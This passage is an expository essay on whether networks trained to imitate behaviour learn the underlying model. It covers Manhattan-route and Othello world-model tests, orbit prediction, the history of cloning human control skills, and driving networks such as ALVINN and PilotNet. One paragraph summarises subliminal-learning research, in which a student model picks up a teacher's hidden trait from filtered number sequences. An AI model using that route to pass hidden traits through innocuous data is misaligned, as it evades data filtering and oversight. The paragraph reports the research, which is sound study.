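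A model's legal turns are weaker evidence than they seem that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4, the game of dropping discs into seven columns, in which each column is 1,000 discs high. A model that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same junction and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also a legal continuation of the other. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for treating such pairs alike, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the second network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because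 adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

Vafa and colleagues created detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. This had a large effect on the percentage of routes that remained valid, as the table shows.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
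| Shortest, altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A similar difference appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, while one trained on human championship games did badly and failed as soon as it was forced off its preferred moves. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from skilled people, because they don't act at random. A network can predict them in the few situations they keep to without learning much about other situations.

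But the network trained on random wandering probably did have a coherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the current junction almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. From the activity for a junction and a legal turn, they could also identify the correct next junction in 89 per cent of cases. When they changed the encoded position to a junction beside the destination, the network's next turn usually led to the destination, so it was using the map.

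The network failed to keep track of its position. Late in a long ride that was still far from its destination, the activity marking the true junction weakened, and activity for another junction could produce an illegal turn. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of situations in ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent of those in the rides used to draw the map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the stricter test and found that the network had located the shared junction correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

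So prediction accuracy alone does not establish whether a model has the right variables. A clone that leaves the road might still represent the driver's lane position and lose track of it only in unfamiliar places. This possibility does not explain away the failures of the networks trained on shortest routes, which failed far sooner and whose training data is closer to a record of purposeful driving. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed account concerns the network trained on random wandering.

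### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this force law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of the planets. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

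The test for Newton's law was whether the network could learn to report forces from only a few examples, as a network that already computes them should. After further training on true forces, its estimates were still poor, and a program that searches for equations could not find Newton's law in them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law.

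The method gave a similar result for Othello. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. This is consistent with the probe results, because a network can hold information about the whole board and still rely mainly on the part that determines legal moves when it learns a new task.

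*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which made the network better at recovering from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its hidden units encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only roughly, at about 0.9. With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999.

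The mathematics makes this less surprising. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms only continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that receives just two positions can predict the bend in the path only by computing something equivalent to the force. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, and in these experiments it also made the better predictions. Choosing the model that predicts best would have meant choosing the one that works less like Newton's law.

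Liu and colleagues knew that two positions were enough because they knew the law they wanted the network to find. An engineer restricting a clone in the same way would need to know how much of the recent past the driver uses, which is part of what the clone was supposed to reveal.

### Copies that start from the same place

Some copies acquire more than their training data appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to train another copy of the model, which had not been given the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The effect did not generally appear when the model trained on the numbers came from a different base model, so the numbers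 did not contain information about owls that any model could learn.

They reproduced the effect in a small digit-recognising network. They gave the teacher three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning, and trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real digits, although its training had included no digits or labels. This worked only if the student started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

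Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simple case shows the idea. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + εv, where ε is small and v is the direction in which the teacher has changed. For any input, let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJv. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of εJᵀJv. The step's component along v is proportional to |Jv|², which cannot be negative, so on any input the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all. That direction includes the changes responsible for the teacher's other traits.

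The argument requires the teacher to be close to the student. That is probably why shared initial weights did not help Stanton's students, whose teachers had moved far from those weights during training.

A network trained on a driver's log starts far from her brain. It has a different architecture, and there is no agreed way to match its weights to her synapses, so the argument gives no reason to expect the network to learn more from her steering than any other learner would. A human pupil may be better placed, because evolution and development have given pupil and instructor similar brains, but no experiment of this kind has tested that. Ma and Peters' advice to train networks first on tasks like those that shaped human abilities could bring a network's starting point closer to a person's, though nobody knows how close it would have to be. In Stanton's experiments, a quarter of the teacher's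 final weights was too little even for a student with an identical architecture.

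## Copies of people balancing poles, flying aircraft and operating cranes

Researchers were copying people's skills decades before they trained one neural network to imitate another. They started with balancing tasks, which take practice even though a few numbers can describe the situation at any moment. Four numbers are enough for a pole hinged to a moving cart: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. With so few inputs, a researcher can write out the copied rule in full and compare it with what the person says about the task.

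### Balancing in the 1960s

At the Physiological Laboratory in Cambridge, Donaldson (1964), in *Error Decorrelation Studies on a Human Operator Performing a Balancing Task*, found that a delay followed by a "three-term controller" described his operator fairly well. If e is the error and τ the delay, the operator's action at time t is

u(t) = K₁·e(t − τ) + K₂·(rate of change of e at t − τ) + K₃·(sum of e up to t − τ)

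Driver A's steering rule, which uses her offset and heading, is much like the first two terms, because a car's heading determines how fast its offset changes. Donaldson's model also predicted the operator's characteristic frequency. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, think Donaldson was probably the first to do behavioural cloning, about three decades before Donald Michie named it.

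Stanford's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists a 1964 paper by Widrow and F. W. Smith on control systems that recognise patterns. Widrow's learning device, Adaline, multiplied each input by a weight, added the products and used the sign of the sum to choose a direction. Teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College describe how it received the four numbers for the pole and cart and learned to produce the same force as a working controller, which may have been a person or a machine. Widrow and his colleague Tolat later replaced the numbers with pairs of tiny images taken a tenth of a second apart. The second image made it possible to tell which way the pole was moving. After training on 4,225 pairs, an Adaline with one weight for each of the 110 pixels had an error of 3.4 per cent.

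Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers had written BOXES, a program that divided the range of each of the four numbers into intervals and stored a push for every combination. They then brought people into the experiment and described the results in *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task* (Chambers and Michie, 1969). Suc and Bratko credit them as the first to acquire rules for a real-time control skill.

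Michie built a research programme around skills that people cannot put into words. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) calls these skills sub-cognitive. A fighter pilot, for example, usually knows what she is trying to achieve but has to react too fast for conscious thought. Michie and his colleagues wanted their programs to find rules that people could read, because these might explain the skill and help train beginners.

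Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, claimed that a program given enough of a trained expert's "input-output behaviour" can construct rules that behave similarly. They called the results "symbolic representations of subcognitive behaviours". A person can represent a behaviour accurately without knowing what produces it, so although the word "representations" suggests more, the claim is only that the rules behave like the expert.

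### Learning to fly a Cessna

For *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), three people each flew a simulated aircraft thirty times along the same route. They took off, levelled out, turned right, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. The simulator recorded up to 1,000 control actions per flight, or about 90,000 in all. Sammut and colleagues kept each pilot's logs separate because people can fly the same route in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle, and another with the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose.

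A program called C4.5 turned each pilot's log into decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the measurements that leads to an action. There was a separate tree for each of four controls in each of the seven stages, or 28 trees for a complete flight. One tree for the elevators at take-off was very short:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, hold the elevators level.
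- Otherwise, if the aircraft is moving, pull the stick back firmly.

The nose usually rose to about 11 degrees before the rule took effect, because the autopilot had a built-in delay. That was close to the angle the pilot reached.

Sammut and colleagues devised the pilots' plan themselves rather than deriving it from the logs. They chose the seven stages, told the pilots what they were, and wrote the code that switched from one set of trees to the next. They also had to guess how long each pilot took to react. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) admit that nobody can tell from the log which event prompted an action, and that pilots often prepare a response before it is needed. In a later version of the experiment, in *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning* (Shiraz and Sammut), the response time was one second in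 every stage, during which an aircraft flying at 100 knots travels about 50 metres.

How a tree is chosen also limits what it can reveal about the pilot. C4.5 can prune a tree by cutting branches that rest on few examples or add little to its accuracy. Sammut and colleagues pruned more and more heavily until the aircraft could no longer complete the task, then kept the smallest tree that still worked. This is a good way to get a short, useful autopilot, but it may remove branches that described something the pilot really did.

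*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reports that researchers had made successful clones in every domain they tried, but could not rely on getting one from a given set of records, and that the successful clones often failed when the task changed slightly. According to Suc and Bratko, typically well under half of the controllers that a program produced were successful. Rui Camacho later wrote that experiments including his own with Michie had revealed a lack of robustness. The claim of 1994 therefore holds for the original task, but records that are sufficient to reproduce a performance may not be sufficient to reproduce the skill.

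Shiraz and Sammut tried to combine pilots' demonstrations with their explanations. A pilot watched the autopilot fly, paused it when it made a mistake, and looked at the rule responsible. She could then add an exception, or take the controls and let a program learn a new rule from what she did. Pilots found it easier to reason about their goals than about rapid responses. This supports Michie's view that part of the skill is hard to put into words, but it also means the resulting rules were partly the pilot's own theory of how she flew.

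### Moving a load on a crane

A crane operator's skill lies mostly in controlling the swing of the load, which hangs by a rope from a moving trolley. Beginners slow the trolley and wait for the swing to die away. As Sammut describes it, an experienced operator starts the trolley, slows it so that the load overtakes it, and then speeds up to catch the load just above its target.

Tanja Urbančič and Bratko studied volunteers on a crane simulator. Six saw a picture of the crane, while another six saw only instrument readings and did not know they were operating a crane. The two groups did equally well, and Sammut concludes that a physical model of the crane gave no advantage. Equal performance is weak evidence about how the volunteers did the task, because each group was small and people can reach the same standard in different ways.

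Operators also tried to explain their skill to a beginner. Bratko reports that nobody could turn these instructions into a working program, but he found the operators' vocabulary informative. One operator would change the force "a little before the next minimum" of a speed that was rising and falling. A program following that instruction would need to know how the speed had been changing, not just its current value.

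Urbančič and Bratko's clones were regression trees, which end in numbers or formulas instead of named actions. These worked best with records from slow, cautious operators, and had trouble with the swing. Suc and Bratko later took the fastest operator's record and looked for an equation that described his trolley's speed, v:

v = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ

Here X is the trolley's position, which goes from 0 at the start to 60 at the target, and φ is the angle of the rope. The terms in X raise the speed until the trolley is a little less than halfway across, then lower it. With the rope vertical at the target, the formula gives a speed of −0.18, nearly a standstill. The last term makes the trolley speed up as the rope angle increases and slow down as it decreases. This damps the swing, and only the most experienced operator could do it well.

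The controller based on this equation was faster than the operator had been. Faster operators usually yielded better controllers, so the controllers had captured something about the individual operators and not only about cranes. But the equation gives only the trolley's target speed. To find the forces needed to produce that speed, the controller used a separately learned model of the crane's movements, and an operator might do this quite differently.

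Suc and Bratko also replaced the terms of the equation with randomly generated functions that rose and fell in the same ranges, and found that the exact choice of functions was not crucial for success. A beginner can therefore learn the strategy without learning any numbers. For the same reason, the controller's success is not evidence that the operator used this equation rather than another with the same general shape.

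### Two copies of one student's balancing

Bratko's pole-balancing study compares a person's attempt to explain his skill with two clones of it. Eight students had up to 150 trials each to learn to control a simulated pole and cart. They saw four bars labelled A, B, C and D, without knowing what the bars represented. The cart started two metres from the centre of its track. A student had to bring it to the centre and keep it there for two seconds without letting the pole lean more than 45 degrees. The only choice at any moment was to push left or right with 10 newtons. To make the task easier, Bratko slowed the simulation to an eighth of normal speed.

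He then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write their method as a computer program. They worked for about a week, and their programs were typically about 30 lines long. None of the programs completed the task. The last version moved the cart to the centre but dropped the pole when slowing the cart down. Yet a textbook controller for this system needs only one line, which adds weighted values of the four variables and pushes in the direction given by the sign of the sum.

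The students explained that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not aware of. They also pointed out that the program could use only the current values of the four variables. When they controlled the system by hand, they had paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in one direction.

One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later used a machine-learning program to copy himself. By then he knew that the system was a pole and cart, and he could see an animation of it. He recorded two careful demonstrations, from opposite ends of the track, and used the first ten seconds of each. He made them to teach the program, and they may have differed from the way he had balanced the pole when he could see only four bars.

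The program produced several regression trees that could do the task. The one Bratko examined had three formulas, each a weighted sum of the four variables. It balanced the pole well, but not the way Zalar did. Zalar usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight opportunities to change, whereas the tree reversed its push at almost every opportunity, about five times as often. Bratko thought its movements looked more like the textbook controller's than Zalar's.

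Bratko then gave another learning program the same demonstrations in a different form. He reduced each variable to positive, zero or negative, added the direction of the previous push, and removed moments at which none of these had changed, which left about 400 of the original 999. The new tree described a simple strategy. A person who is pushing left keeps pushing left while the pole is rotating left. If the pole leans left but is coming back up, the person keeps pushing left until it is upright or nearly so. The rules for pushing right are the mirror image. When the pole was rotating in the direction of his last push, or not rotating, Zalar pushed the same way again in 190 of 191 cases.

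Including the previous push explains much of the difference in style. A rule that uses only the current state reverses the force whenever the state crosses a boundary, and the state may cross back almost at once. A rule that also uses the previous push can keep pushing in the same direction until the pole has moved some distance. Similarly, household thermostats avoid constant switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

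Bratko considered the second tree "a likely correct reconstruction" of the skill. It matches the students' remarks about what they paid attention to, and a person could follow it without reading exact numbers. But he had chosen the form of the inputs to suit those remarks, and picked this tree from several because it seemed to express the strategy most neatly. Pylyshyn worried about a similar freedom to adjust a model after the fact.

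The second tree was also not a complete controller. It gave a range of angles at which to reverse the push, but not the exact angle. Bratko found suitable angles by comparing the clone's movements with Zalar's. One setting reversed a push to the right when the pole had fallen back to 40 per cent of its last maximum angle. He then worked out by experiment when the cart should accelerate to the left or right. The finished clone moved much like Zalar and tolerated changes in the starting position and the properties of the cart. Since Bratko had adjusted it to move like Zalar, the resemblance is weaker evidence than if the tree had produced it unaided.

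### When the copy performs better than the person

Clones sometimes do a task better than the people they copy. Michie called this the clean-up effect, and researchers have seen it with poles, aircraft and cranes. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, measured it in a project they described as reverse engineering human control skills. One of them flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, using only the instruments. Half of the turns were used for training and the other half were held out.

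The clone's design followed a theory of how people correct errors. It determined whether a control needed changing, then by how much, and then waited for the effect. It also had a built-in delay to represent the pilot's reaction time. The table shows the average distance from the target values in the held-out turns. The trees made by C4.5 test one measurement at a time, while those made by a program called CART can also test weighted sums of measurements.

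| Deviation from target | Pilot | C4.5 clone | CART clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (feet) | 21 | 34 | 14 |
| Climb rate (feet per minute) | 194 | 94 | 104 |
| Bank angle (degrees) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both clones completed all 90 turns. The CART clone was steadier than the pilot on every measure, and the C4.5 clone was steadier on every measure except altitude.

The usual explanation for why a clone can outperform the pilot it learned from is that a person's actions combine a consistent rule with lapses of attention and other random variation. The variation changes from one occasion to the next, so a program that looks for regularities drops it and keeps the rule. If that is right, the clone could be applying the pilot's own rule more consistently than she does.

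However, better performance is poor evidence that this has happened. Zalar's first clone did the task well with a different style of control. A program also gets exact instrument readings and moves the controls without a tremor, so it might fly more steadily than a pilot even with a slightly worse rule. And a learning program cannot distinguish a lapse from a decision whose cause is missing from the log. Bratko's second tree left out the cart's position and speed because their influence on Zalar's pushes looked too irregular. But Zalar had to bring the cart to the centre, which he could hardly have done without taking its position into account. Pruning had removed part of the skill as if it were noise, and Bratko had to put it back by hand.

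Camacho and Brazdil's results also show that how well a clone predicts a pilot's actions does not determine how well it flies. In the logs, moments without a control change outnumbered the others by 36 to 1, so they trained the first part of the clone, which predicted whether the pilot would act, on equal numbers of each. Even the CART clone got this wrong in about 37 per cent of held-out cases, where random guessing on balanced data would be wrong in half. A third clone, made of logical rules and equations, predicted the pilot's actions about as well as the CART clone and estimated the size of his corrections slightly better, but it could not complete the 90 turns. Its equations sometimes produced very large control movements in unfamiliar situations, which made the aircraft unstable.

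### The crossover model

Control engineers had been describing human operators differently, by how they respond to errors that oscillate at different frequencies. About a hundred specialists discussed such models at a 1969 conference on manual control at MIT (NASA, 1970). In a typical experiment, a person moves a stick to keep a marker on a target. A function Yp gives the size and timing of her stick movements at each frequency ω, and Yc does the same for the vehicle's response to the stick. Their product describes one trip round the loop, from the error through the person and the vehicle.

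In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that this product had nearly the same form for many vehicles:

YpYc ≈ ωc·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

This is the crossover model, which applies near the crossover frequency ωc, where the loop returns an oscillation at its original size. Slower oscillations come back larger and faster ones smaller. Here j is the square root of −1, and dividing by it delays an oscillation by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The term e^(−jωτ) adds a delay of τ seconds, which includes the person's reaction time and the time her muscles take to respond.

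The delay limits how hard she can correct an error. If ωc is 4 radians per second and τ is 0.2 seconds, the total lag at the crossover frequency is 90 + 46 = 136 degrees. With the same delay, raising ωc to 7.9 radians per second would increase the lag to 180 degrees. Her corrections would then reinforce the error, and the marker would never settle.

When the vehicle changes, the person has to change what she does to keep the product in the same form. The table comes from dividing the crossover model by three simple vehicles, each with a constant K.

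| What the stick controls | Yc | Yp near ωc | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker's position | K | (ωc/K)·e^(−jωτ)/(jω) | Keeps moving the stick for as long as there is an error |
| Its speed | K/(jω) | (ωc/K)·e^(−jωτ) | Moves the stick in proportion to the error |
| Its acceleration | K/(jω)² | (ωc/K)·jω·e^(−jωτ) | Moves the stick in proportion to how fast the error is changing |

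Part of what an engineer recovers from such an experiment therefore reflects the task rather than the person. The delay is mostly a property of the person, although it varies somewhat with the vehicle. But any controller with a similar delay, human or machine, would need a rule of the same form as hers. A program could learn this form either by copying her or by practising the task without ever seeing her.

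If the stick switched from controlling the marker's speed to controlling its acceleration, a clone with the old rule would make the marker swing more and more widely. The person would notice and change her rule. *Adaptive Manual Control* (van Ham, 2021) studied how people respond to such sudden changes, and *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach* (Lu, 2018) investigated the limits of their ability to adapt. Records of a person controlling one unchanging vehicle contain the rule she settled on, but very little about how she found it.

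### Why the operator needs an outside disturbance

Even the rule that a person settled on can be hard to estimate, because her actions affect what she sees next. Suppose that the target stays still and nothing disturbs the vehicle. Every error is then a result of her own earlier movements, so error = −Yc × stick. If an engineer compares the stick with the error one frequency at a time, the answer is

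stick ÷ error = −1/Yc

This is a description of the vehicle turned upside down, and contains nothing about the person.

The same problem can affect a clone of a driver. A driver on a straight, windless road might correct half of her offset from the lane centre every second. Her hands also drift a little, and each second's drift is 80 per cent of the previous one plus a new random amount. An engineer who fits a straight line to her steering against her offset will conclude that she corrects only 7 per cent of the offset. When her hands drift to the left, the car moves left, and a second later they are often still drifting the same way. The log therefore contains many moments when she is left of centre and steering left, so the fit underestimates her correction. A longer log would not fix this error, but it would make the engineer more confident in the estimate.

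If her drifts did not last from one second to the next, the same fit would give the right answer, so records without an outside disturbance can sometimes be useful. Donaldson intended his method for situations where the experimenter could not disturb the loop, and his paper discusses the theoretical pitfalls. But an engineer needs to know something about the person's random variation to use such records safely, and that variation is usually unknown.

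Disturbing the loop on purpose is easier. If gusts of wind also push the car sideways, with ten times the variance of the driver's drifts, the simple fit gives a correction of 42 per cent, much closer to the true 50. If the log includes the gusts, the engineer can get an even more accurate estimate by comparing how the driver's steering and offset respond to them. The driver's drifts are unrelated to the wind, so they average out, and the estimate approaches 50 per cent as the log grows. In the laboratory, engineers often use a sum of several sine waves as the disturbance, as in *Parameter estimation in linear models of the human operator*, and measure the response at each frequency.

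Another reason Michie's followers came to use disturbances was that a log of flying in calm air, like a log of expert driving, contains few examples of how to recover from an error. Sammut reports that in 1994 Arentz trained autopilots on flights through simulated turbulence, and that these autopilots coped much better with changes in flying conditions.

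## Networks trained to steer from camera images and human steering

A flight simulator's log records quantities such as altitude and bank angle, but a network that steers from camera images has to work out quantities such as lane position from the images. Researchers can look for those quantities inside the network and ask whether human drivers use them too.

### How ALVINN learned to steer

Dean Pomerleau's first version of ALVINN learned from computer-generated road scenes rather than from a driver. *ALVINN*, his paper for a 1988 conference, describes a program he wrote that drew 1,200 scenes in varied positions and lighting. The program also calculated the correct steering for each scene, which was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the middle of the road seven metres ahead.

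This network had 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 came from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and 256 from a coarse laser image of obstacles. The last input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The network also had 29 hidden units, 45 outputs for steering and one output for the road's relative brightness. After 40 passes through the scenes, its steering was within two output units of the correct one in about 90 per cent of new simulated images. It then drove a converted van along 400 metres of woodland path at half a metre per second.

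The second version learned from a person at the wheel. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reduced the network to 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, which cut the number of connections from about 36,600 to 4,950. While someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the system repeated these steps:

1. It paired the latest camera image with the driver's current steering direction.
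2. It made 14 shifted and rotated copies of the image, and calculated a steering direction for each.
3. It put the 15 new pairs into a store of 200, in place of older pairs with similar steering directions.
4. It adjusted the network's weights once, using all 200 pairs.

After about 50 rounds of training, which took roughly five minutes, the network could steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. In those rounds the driver supplied only about 50 steering directions, and a formula supplied the other 700. The formula assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, so most of the training data was based partly on an assumption about how people steer.

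Each of the 30 outputs stands for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. In the 1988 version, the training target was a "hill" of values centred on the correct direction: 1.00 at the peak, then 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 on either side. That version simply used the output with the highest value. The later one took the centre of mass of the hill around the highest value, which allows finer corrections. Suppose that outputs 17 to 20 have the values 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the rest are zero. The steering direction is then

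(17 × 0.3 + 18 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 2.2 ≈ 18.4

which is about three places to the right of straight ahead. At a fork, the 1988 network could produce a separate hill for each road, and its steering tended to swing between them.

### What the hidden units detected

In a network with a single hidden layer, it is fairly easy to see what a hidden unit responds to, because its incoming weights can be drawn as a picture the size of the camera image. Pomerleau found that what the hidden units responded to depended heavily on the training roads.

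| Training roads | Source of the steering | What the hidden units detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all one width | Calculation | Whole roads, in one to three positions per unit |
| Simulated, widely varying widths | Calculation | A single edge of the road |
| Real, single lane | A driver | Road edges and road-shaped areas |
| Real, several lanes | A driver | Painted lines |
| Real dirt road with a ditch on the right | A driver | Mainly the ditch |

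A network can use one template to fit the whole road if every road has the same width. When widths vary, the same left-edge position is compatible with many steering directions, so the network has to combine units that detect the left edge with units that detect the right. The imaginary clone that ignored the right-hand lane marking also depended on a constant width.

Pomerleau considered this an advantage, because "the data, not the programmer" determined which features mattered. The 1988 network took half an hour to train, while his colleagues had spent many months adjusting conventional programs to reach a similar standard. But it is a disadvantage for anyone hoping to learn about drivers. The first two networks in the table had no driver to copy, yet their road and edge detectors look as sensible as the features in the networks that did. Sensible features are therefore poor evidence that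 a network has acquired anything from a person's thinking.

The choice of roads would also affect what we concluded about a single driver. If she drove on roads of one width and then on roads of many widths, networks trained on the two logs would probably contain different features. They would differ even if she looked at the same things on both sets of roads, so we would have to test her to find out whether she had changed what she looks at.

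### DAVE-2 and its successors

NVIDIA's engineers returned to Pomerleau's idea with much more data and computing power. To train their system, DAVE-2, they recorded about 72 hours of driving with three cameras behind the windscreen (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra frames of bends so that the network would not just learn to go straight.

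The target was 1/r, where r is the radius of the car's turn in metres. It is 0.0033 on a bend with a 300-metre radius and 0 on a straight road, where r would be infinite. Because 1/r describes the turn rather than the angle of the steering wheel, it does not depend on the car's geometry. Training minimised the squared difference between the network's output and the target. If people in similar situations sometimes go left and sometimes right, the output that minimises this error is the average, which may not match what any of them did.

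The network had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. A convolutional layer moves small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. The result is a feature map for each filter, showing where its pattern occurs. Because the weights are reused, the network had 27 million connections but only about 250,000 adjustable parameters.

On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered for about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns into other roads. It also drove ten miles of motorway without help. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted six seconds for each human intervention, and at that rate 98 per cent would mean an intervention every five minutes. The network's feature maps showed the outline of an unpaved road in one image and mostly noise in an image of a forest. It had learned to detect roads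 with steering as its only training signal, but ALVINN had already done the same using steering calculated by a program.

The group renamed the system PilotNet and later changed its output to a path for the car to follow. At first they trained it to predict the path the human driver had taken. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, found that networks trained this way could score well in simulation but drive badly on the road, because they relied on image distortions that revealed where the human had driven. The group therefore replaced the human path with the centre of the lane, marked by hand.

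Early versions of PilotNet steered about 10 km on a motorway between human takeovers, and the best version in 2020 steered about 500 km. In simulation, that version typically strayed 20 cm from the lane centre, compared with 34 cm for human drivers. Part of the progress came from no longer training the network to copy the driver's steering, though many other improvements contributed. Drivers still determined which roads and lanes appeared in the data, but their position within the lane no longer affected the training target, so we can learn nothing from the network about how they chose that position.

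### Which pixels affect the steering

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made such maps for PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. They averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer. Starting from the last layer, they enlarged the average to the size of the previous layer's average, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result until they reached the camera image. A region stands out only if it is active in every layer.

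The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars, and grass at the edge of an unmarked road, but not a pedestrian crossing line that ran across the direction of travel. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that this shows how PilotNet "mirrors the way human drivers would use these visual cues".

The maps alone cannot support even a claim about the network. The procedure uses only the convolutional layers, so the three layers that turn features into steering have no effect on the result. Replacing those three layers' weights with random numbers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the map unchanged.

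In a second experiment, Bojarski and colleagues took 200 images and moved the highlighted regions sideways, leaving the rest in place. PilotNet's steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. The highlighted regions therefore do influence the steering, but the test is less precise than the maps suggest, because each region included a margin of 30 pixels and the images that early versions of PilotNet received were only about 65 pixels high.

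Other saliency methods have similar weaknesses. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gradually replaced networks' trained weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. A useful map should change in both cases. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed as the weights became random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's output, passed the checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the image contains several objects and only one determines the label. It also points out that the correct map is generally unknown.

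Even a perfect map would show only where the relevant information is in the image. Driver A steers by offset and heading, and driver B steers by two points on the road ahead, but both could use the same lane markings. Networks using their rules could therefore have the same map. A map is more useful for ruling out steering rules. If moving the right-hand marking never changed a network's steering, we would know that the network did not compare the distances to the two markings. We would still not know whether the driver did, and the 2017 experiments included no measurements of drivers.

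### Driving data from thousands of hours and many people

Driving companies now have far more data than NVIDIA had in 2016. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, about 6,000 times as much as DAVE-2 had. They excluded all miles that the cars drove themselves. Other software first converts the sensor data into positions, speeds, road lines and the state of traffic lights, and the network receives these instead of camera images. From five seconds of this history, it predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once, who can include pedestrians, cyclists and Waymo's own car.

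The loss fell as a power law of the total computation used in training, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by roughly the same proportion. Larger networks also drove better in simulation. With ten times the computation, the best network had about 4.3 times as many parameters, but it was still about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same amount of computation.

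Some of this favours the optimists, since a fairly small network cannot memorise many of its 541 million training examples and has to find regularities instead. But these are regularities across many drivers. Suppose half of the drivers begin to brake 60 metres before a junction and the other half 40 metres before it. The best network gives each distance a probability of one half unless something in the history identifies the driver, and that does not correctly describe any one driver.

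Improvement with more data also does not show that a network is learning how people think. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares clones with networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Both kinds improved predictably with the number of driving scenes. The clones approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, while the reinforcement learning networks had nearly stopped improving by 10,000. A network can therefore improve in the same way without copying anybody's actions.

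The British company Wayve found a power law in a different kind of network. Its *GAIA-1* (2023) is a world model, which predicts what will happen next, in this case as video. Wayve's researchers predicted the full model's performance from models trained with less than a twentieth of the computation. Much of what such a model learns is about roads, weather and other traffic, and would be just as useful for predicting the view from a car driven by a machine.

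### Reasons that the driver never gave

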